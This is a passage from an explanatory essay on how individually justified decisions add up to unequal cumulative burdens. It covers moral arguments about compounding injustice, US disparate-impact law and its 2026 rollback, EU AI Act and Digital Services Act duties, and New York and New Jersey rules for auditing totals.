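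A fixed number of places also makes it harder to avoid losses. An employer with ten jobs can't hire an extra person from B without turning away someone else. The "Rawlsian" target in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* spares the better-off group in a model where the lender can approve any number of people. With a fixed number of places, even that target could lower A's rate.

### Helping the people already refused

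A new rule still doesn't help earlier applicants unless the lender reopens their cases. In the first example, the lender could review the 325 people from B whom it refused and approve the 25 closest to the cut-off, raising B's total to 200 approvals out of 500. The shield would then have to add only five approvals among the next 100 applicants instead of 30, and most of the benefit would go to people who had borne the burden.

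Reopening cases works best when the person still wants what the organization refused. A platform can restore an account, and a welfare office can pay a benefit late. But a refused borrower may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere, and a utility cannot undo a power cut that left a household without electricity overnight.

Compensation is possible in those cases, but the organization has to decide who should get it. If a fairer process would have approved 25 more people and each of them lost $2,000, the total loss is $50,000. If the lender can't identify those 25 from its records, it could divide the money among all 325 refused applicants, or about $154 each. The 25 would then get far too little, and the other 300 would be compensated for a loss they didn't have. Keeping each applicant's score and the reason for refusal would let the lender direct the money more accurately.

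## Who is responsible for the total, and what must they check?

Compensation is easiest to justify when an organization has made a mistake, but nobody made one in the water-main example. Whether the city still owes Hillside anything is a moral question that current law only partly settles.

### If each decision was justified, is anyone wronged?

Suppose Dana applies to a lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default. The lender correctly estimates that she has a 76% chance of repaying. The loan would lose $200 on average, so the lender refuses. Under the assumptions of the 2018 lending simulation, the loan would have raised her expected credit score by 21 points. A former employer had illegally paid Dana less than her white colleagues, which left her with no savings. Without that underpayment, her chance of repaying would have been 85%.

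On one view, the lender is not at fault. Its estimate was accurate, repayment is relevant to lending, and everyone faced the same cut-off. The employer wronged Dana, so the employer should pay. If the lender approved everyone like her, it would have to recover the losses from other borrowers, some of them no richer than she is. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, takes a similar position. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's objection that people blame institutions for disparities that exist outside them.

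The legal scholar Deborah Hellman disagrees. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she argues that people have a reason not to make the effects of an injustice worse, even when somebody else committed it. One of her examples is insurers that refused to cover victims of domestic violence because of their higher risk. The predictions may have been accurate, but the insurers made the abuse a reason for a further harm. Dana's lender similarly refuses her because of the effects of her underpayment, and the refusal then keeps her from building a credit history.

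In Hellman's view, other reasons can outweigh this one. Approving Dana would cost the lender $200 on average, which it might accept. If her chance of repaying were only 25%, the loan would lose $2,750 on average and lower her expected score by about 94 points, so a refusal would be better for both Dana and the lender.

Suppose Eli also has a 76% chance of repaying, but because of an illness that was nobody's fault. Under Hellman's argument, the lender has a reason to approve Dana that doesn't apply to Eli, although a loan would help both equally. But a lender rarely knows why someone is a poor risk, and would have to investigate every applicant's past to apply the argument case by case. Applying it when choosing the rule is more practical, because the lender can find out that a requirement penalizes people for past housing segregation without questioning any applicant.

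Benjamin Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) separates the objection that a decision compounds an earlier wrong to a particular person from the objection that many decisions together sustain a pattern of unequal status and opportunity. The second objection fits a cumulative burden better because it does not require tracing each person's disadvantage to an earlier wrong.

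The political philosopher Iris Marion Young also started from the overall pattern. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer has bought the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car so she can reach her job from a place she can afford. She then can't pay the new landlord's deposit of three months' rent, and she faces homelessness although nobody has broken the law or treated her especially badly. Young called this structural injustice, in which many people following accepted rules together put a whole class of people at risk of deprivation while giving others more options.

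Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, and that people who have more power or gain more from the process should do more. She didn't conclude that each landlord owes Sandy compensation.

Suppose no employer broke the law in Dana's case, and she is a poor risk only because a factory closed and her rent went up. Hellman's argument may then give the lender no reason to approve her. Under Young's argument, the lender would still have a responsibility to help change the conditions that lead to such refusals, for example by joining a fund in which lenders share the losses on first loans. The fund could also reduce the risk lenders take when they approve a new borrower who may later take her business to a rival.

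However, when everyone shares a responsibility, it may be that nobody acts on it. Martha Nussbaum made a related objection in her foreword to Young's book, that people can put this responsibility off forever if they never deserve blame for failing to meet it.

The view that accuracy is enough is convincing for a single refusal but less so for a total, because it assumes that the disparity comes from outside the lender's decisions. If Dana's estimated chance of repaying is low partly because the same lender's earlier refusals kept her credit file thin, the lender is relying on a disadvantage it helped to create. Accuracy is also no basis for choosing between two equally accurate rules that distribute refusals differently. In Hillside, where taking turns would add less than 4% to the total outage, someone has to decide whether a fairer distribution is worth the increase.

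Responsibility for the total should fall to whoever sets the rule and can see its results. A city can add up a year of repairs, while a repair crew sees only the day's job. A software vendor can compare results across its clients. When competing firms use different systems, usually only a public body can get the records needed to see the total.

### Why US law looks at one practice at a time

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work. The Justice Department's legal advisers describe a disparate-impact claim under it in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A claim has three steps:

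1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A total is hard to challenge because workers must identify a particular practice. Suppose the pass rates in the four-stage hiring process described earlier were those of two racial groups, with an impact ratio of 0.94 at every stage and 0.796 at the end. Workers would have to show which stage caused the gap, although each looks harmless alone. Title VII lets them challenge the whole process only if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An employer that records who passes each stage can separate them, so good records can make the total harder to challenge.

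An employer can't use a good total as a defense either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test screened out Black candidates for promotion at a higher rate than white ones, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the law protects the individuals who failed the test as well as the group.

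In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon company, the Court explained why it focused on particular practices. The cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other staff mostly white. The Court reasoned that if such figures were enough to make a case, many employers would have no practical option but to adopt racial quotas. It also wanted to protect employers from liability for the many innocent causes of an imbalance. Congress changed another part of that ruling in 1991, but the Office of Legal Counsel notes that Congress kept the requirement to focus on particular practices.

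Harm spread over several firms is even harder to challenge. Suppose people in two groups apply to the same three employers, each of which accepts 50% of group A and 42% of group B. Each employer's impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employers' decisions about A are independent, 12.5% of A's members are rejected by all three. If all three employers reject the same people in B, 58% of B's members are rejected everywhere they apply. No single employer's practice caused that difference, so the applicants have nobody to sue over it.

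A claim against a shared vendor could fill part of this gap. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California decided in 2024 that a job applicant could sue a provider of screening software on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. But such a claim wouldn't cover cases where employers use different vendors and still reject the same people.

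### What changed in the United States in 2026

In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), federal agencies said that existing law applied to automated systems. They warned that skewed data, opaque models and systems designed without regard for where they would be used could lead to unlawful discrimination. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

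For lenders, the main change is *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published on April 22. Regulation B implements the federal ban on credit discrimination. Since 1977, it had included an "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it fell harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. The new rule removed the test from July 21. According to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a neutral criterion now counts as discrimination under the regulation only if a lender uses it as a proxy, intending to favor or disfavor a protected group.

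Dana could still bring a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. For a car loan, she would have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The new rule also limits one way of correcting a cumulative burden, the special credit programs that for-profit lenders set up for groups that would otherwise struggle to get loans. These lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

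In June, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. In August, the FTC voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims and agreed to relax obligations from three past cases against car dealers and an individual. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that this put the FTC in line with other federal agencies. The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

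The CFPB argues that the credit act bans discrimination but, unlike the laws on employment and housing, has no language about the effects of a practice. It also worries that lenders will consider race to avoid liability, or give up cheaper and more innovative methods because they can't predict the effect on each group.

The Office of Legal Counsel illustrates the concern about race with a case in New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. The fire department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the racial gap and deny promotions to people who had earned them. The FTC adds that almost any policy affects groups differently. It cites law professor Gail Heriot, who promised to give $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could show her a real job qualification with no disparate impact on any protected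 group. She has never had to pay.

Critics answer that intent is hard to prove, especially when software makes the decision. The campaign group Free Press points out in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that most algorithmic models aren't designed to discriminate. Opponents of the CFPB rule argued that the credit act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase the Supreme Court used when it first recognized disparate-impact claims in 1971. They added that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders considering race to avoid liability, and that giving one borrower a loan doesn't normally prevent another from getting one.

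A search for intent would miss most of the cumulative burdens described so far, because a gap can build up without anyone intending it. The administration is right that an unequal total doesn't prove discrimination, and a statistical alarm can't show what caused the gap. But disparate-impact law already requires more than a gap, since an employer can defend a practice that the business needs. The dispute is partly about how strong that defense should be.

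The Office of Legal Counsel would make the employer's defense much stronger. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and a worker would have to find an alternative that serves the purpose equally well. If this standard applied to Hillside, the residents would lose, because taking turns would leave people without water slightly longer in total and so wouldn't be equally effective.

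The opinion advises a federal agency and doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). On September 17, the attorneys general of 14 states, including New York, California and Illinois, opposed the federal change by issuing guidance that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed.

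Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing. It is unclear whether the bill became law. State enforcement could protect borrowers in California, but someone with the same application in another state might have no comparable claim.

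Two lawsuits could restore the federal rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, D.C., partly because the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments on its proposal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, filed on October 29 by the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups. The second suit challenges the end of the effects test, the limits on special credit programs and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs in that suit, so its analysis of the rule comes from one side of the dispute.

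### What European law requires

European discrimination law also covers neutral rules that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. But Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, warn that algorithms can sort people in ways that are unrelated to protected characteristics. Dutch insurers, for example, charged customers more for car insurance if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. Such distinctions could deepen social inequality and still fall outside the law. The people of Hillside would have the same difficulty, because living far from one's neighbors isn't a protected characteristic.

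The EU's AI Act regulates the systems directly. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or decide who gets public benefits. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, which the Act describes as "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

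Article 15 addresses some feedback loops but not burdens that grow by repetition. It would cover a credit model that keeps updating itself with data from the loans it approves, but not a model that never changes, even if that model refused the same people every year. A lender that replaces its model each January with one trained on its own past decisions might also argue that it is exempt because no version continues to learn.

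Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, to collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, the provider must also analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could lead a hiring vendor to look at its models across several employers, but the Act doesn't require anyone to count the applicants rejected by all of those employers. The Act also requires organizations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months, but calculating a yearly total would take a full year of logs.

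EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Digital Services Act already applies to content moderation, which the AI Act doesn't list as high-risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to free expression and non-discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems affect those risks, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent yearly audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. When a user appeals against a removal or suspension, the platform can't leave the decision to software alone.

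This comes closer to a duty to check totals, because the assessment covers the effects of a whole service. But each platform largely chooses how to measure those effects, and the law doesn't require it to report how many people in each group wrongly lose their accounts. Large platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. These figures can understate the harm, because a strike system can turn a small gap in error rates between two languages into a much larger gap in lost accounts.

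### Auditing a tool or weighing a community's burdens

Laws in New York City and New Jersey go beyond single decisions in two different ways. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, which can reveal a gap that affects, for example, Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary.

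The law sets no passing score. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit under another law. The audits don't have to cover age or disability. Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, but a combined ratio can hide gaps at particular positions, as it did in the pymetrics data. The audits also count results by tool, so they can't show that ten employers have rejected the same person.

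Few employers seem to publish audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, and violations are hard to detect.

New Jersey's environmental justice law of 2020 requires the state's environmental agency to consider the burdens already present in an "overburdened" community when a company wants to build certain facilities there. The law covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills, incinerators and large sewage plants. A community counts as overburdened if at least 35% of its households have low incomes, at least 40% of its residents belong to a minority, or at least 40% of its households have limited English.

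The agency's rules list 26 "stressors", such as polluted air, contaminated land and a lack of trees. For each neighborhood, the agency counts how many of these are worse than in a typical community that isn't overburdened, and compares that count with the typical count.

Suppose a neighborhood has 14 such stressors and the comparison figure is 10. A company applies to build a waste facility that meets every emission limit, so the application looks sound on its own. If the facility would add to the neighborhood's burdens and the company can't avoid this, the agency must refuse the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. If a company applies to expand an existing facility, the agency can impose conditions instead.

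The agency only has to decide where the next burden should go, and residents of a neighborhood that already bears more than others have a good argument for putting it elsewhere. The company could object, as Dana's lender might, that it didn't cause the existing burden, but the agency can make this decision without blaming the company.

New Jersey's count has some of the weaknesses of other thresholds. A stressor just above the typical level counts the same as one far above it, and the count reflects current conditions but not how long people have lived with them. The law also applies only when a company needs a permit, so it can't remove an old burden that requires no new permit.

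| Law | Who checks | What they examine | Does it cover several organizations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Workers, the EEOC and courts | One employer's practice | No |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The system's provider | One system's performance while in use | Partly, through its interaction with other AI systems |
| Digital Services Act | The platform, auditors and the European Commission | One service's systemic risks | No |
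| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Selection rates for one hiring tool | Only if they share the tool and auditors combine their data |
| New Jersey's environmental justice law | The state's environmental agency | All listed stressors in a community | Yes |

A utility regulator could adapt New Jersey's approach to power cuts. Before approving a company's plan for shutoffs or repairs, it would look up how many hours each neighborhood had gone without power over the past five years, whatever the cause. If the plan would add outages in neighborhoods whose total was already far above what is typical, the company would have to change it or show that every alternative was much worse. Hiring is harder to treat this way, because a rejected applicant's burden doesn't stay in one place where a regulator can measure it.

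### What an overseer of totals needs

An overseer first needs records that link the decisions about each person or place. Without them, the welfare office described earlier couldn't tell whether denials were spread at random or repeatedly affected the same people. Linking records is easy within one organization, which usually has an account number or address for everyone. For example, the city could track Hillside's outages in a spreadsheet.

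Organizations could link their records by replacing people's names with codes made from a shared secret key, then sending the codes and decisions to an independent body. That body would match the codes and publish only totals. The codes would still be personal data, because anyone with the key could work out whose they were. The body would therefore have to protect the key, limit access and delete old records. It might also withhold any count below ten to protect people's identities, although this would hide burdens on very small groups.

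Employers should never see the linked file. A recruiter who learned that nine others had rejected an applicant might reject the applicant for that reason, so a system meant to detect systemic rejection could cause it.

Group data are harder to get. US rules generally bar lenders from asking car-loan applicants about race, but require mortgage lenders to collect this information. Starting January 1, 2028, a separate CFPB rule will require lenders to collect data on small-business loans. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data won't do and they meet strict safeguards.

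Overseers can also estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the FTC criticizes this method for its high error rates for minorities. This is a better reason to publish the likely error with each estimate than to stop measuring, since an overseer with no group data can't find out whether a gap exists. Overseers could check the estimates against a separate voluntary survey whose answers the lender never sees. Some burdens can be measured without sensitive data, as when a regulator compares outage hours by district.

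The overseer also needs authority to collect records from every organization that contributes to the total. A vendor can provide records for many employers at once, which costs less than asking each employer, but those records won't include employers that use other systems. A national register of every job application would be expensive and intrusive, but a regulator could learn much of what it needs from a random sample, for example by following 10,000 consenting applicants for a year. A sample of that size would reveal a large gap between major groups but might miss one that affected only a few hundred people.

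The overseer should decide what will trigger a review before looking at the results. For power cuts, it could open a review if more than 100 households in a district lose power for over 50 hours in a year and the district's average hours without power are at least twice those of a typical district. The minimum number of households prevents reviews of high ratios that affect only a few people, and the ratio prevents reviews of large districts that pass the minimum only because many people live there. The trigger should start an inquiry rather than a penalty, because a gap can have causes the organization doesn't control.

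Finally, someone must be able to change the rule. New York's auditors can't do this, and the Oversight Board offered Meta only guiding principles in the Board's first account case. A regulator could require the organization to test other rules on its past records and report how each would change the total burden and the cost. If one of those rules narrowed the gap at little cost, the regulator could order the organization to adopt it or explain in public why it won't.

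The US Office of Legal Counsel argues that a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts accept this, a lender could be sued for trying to narrow a racial gap by no longer requiring applicants to have lived at the same address for two years, even though the new rule would apply to everyone.

An overseer could reduce that risk by protecting anyone who has borne too heavy a burden, regardless of group. A regulator could cap each neighborhood's yearly outage hours, or a platform could have a person review every account before closing it. These rules would help most where burdens are heaviest, and nobody would need to know who belongs to which group. They could still leave a gap between groups, because a group can have a higher average burden even if none of its members reaches the cap.
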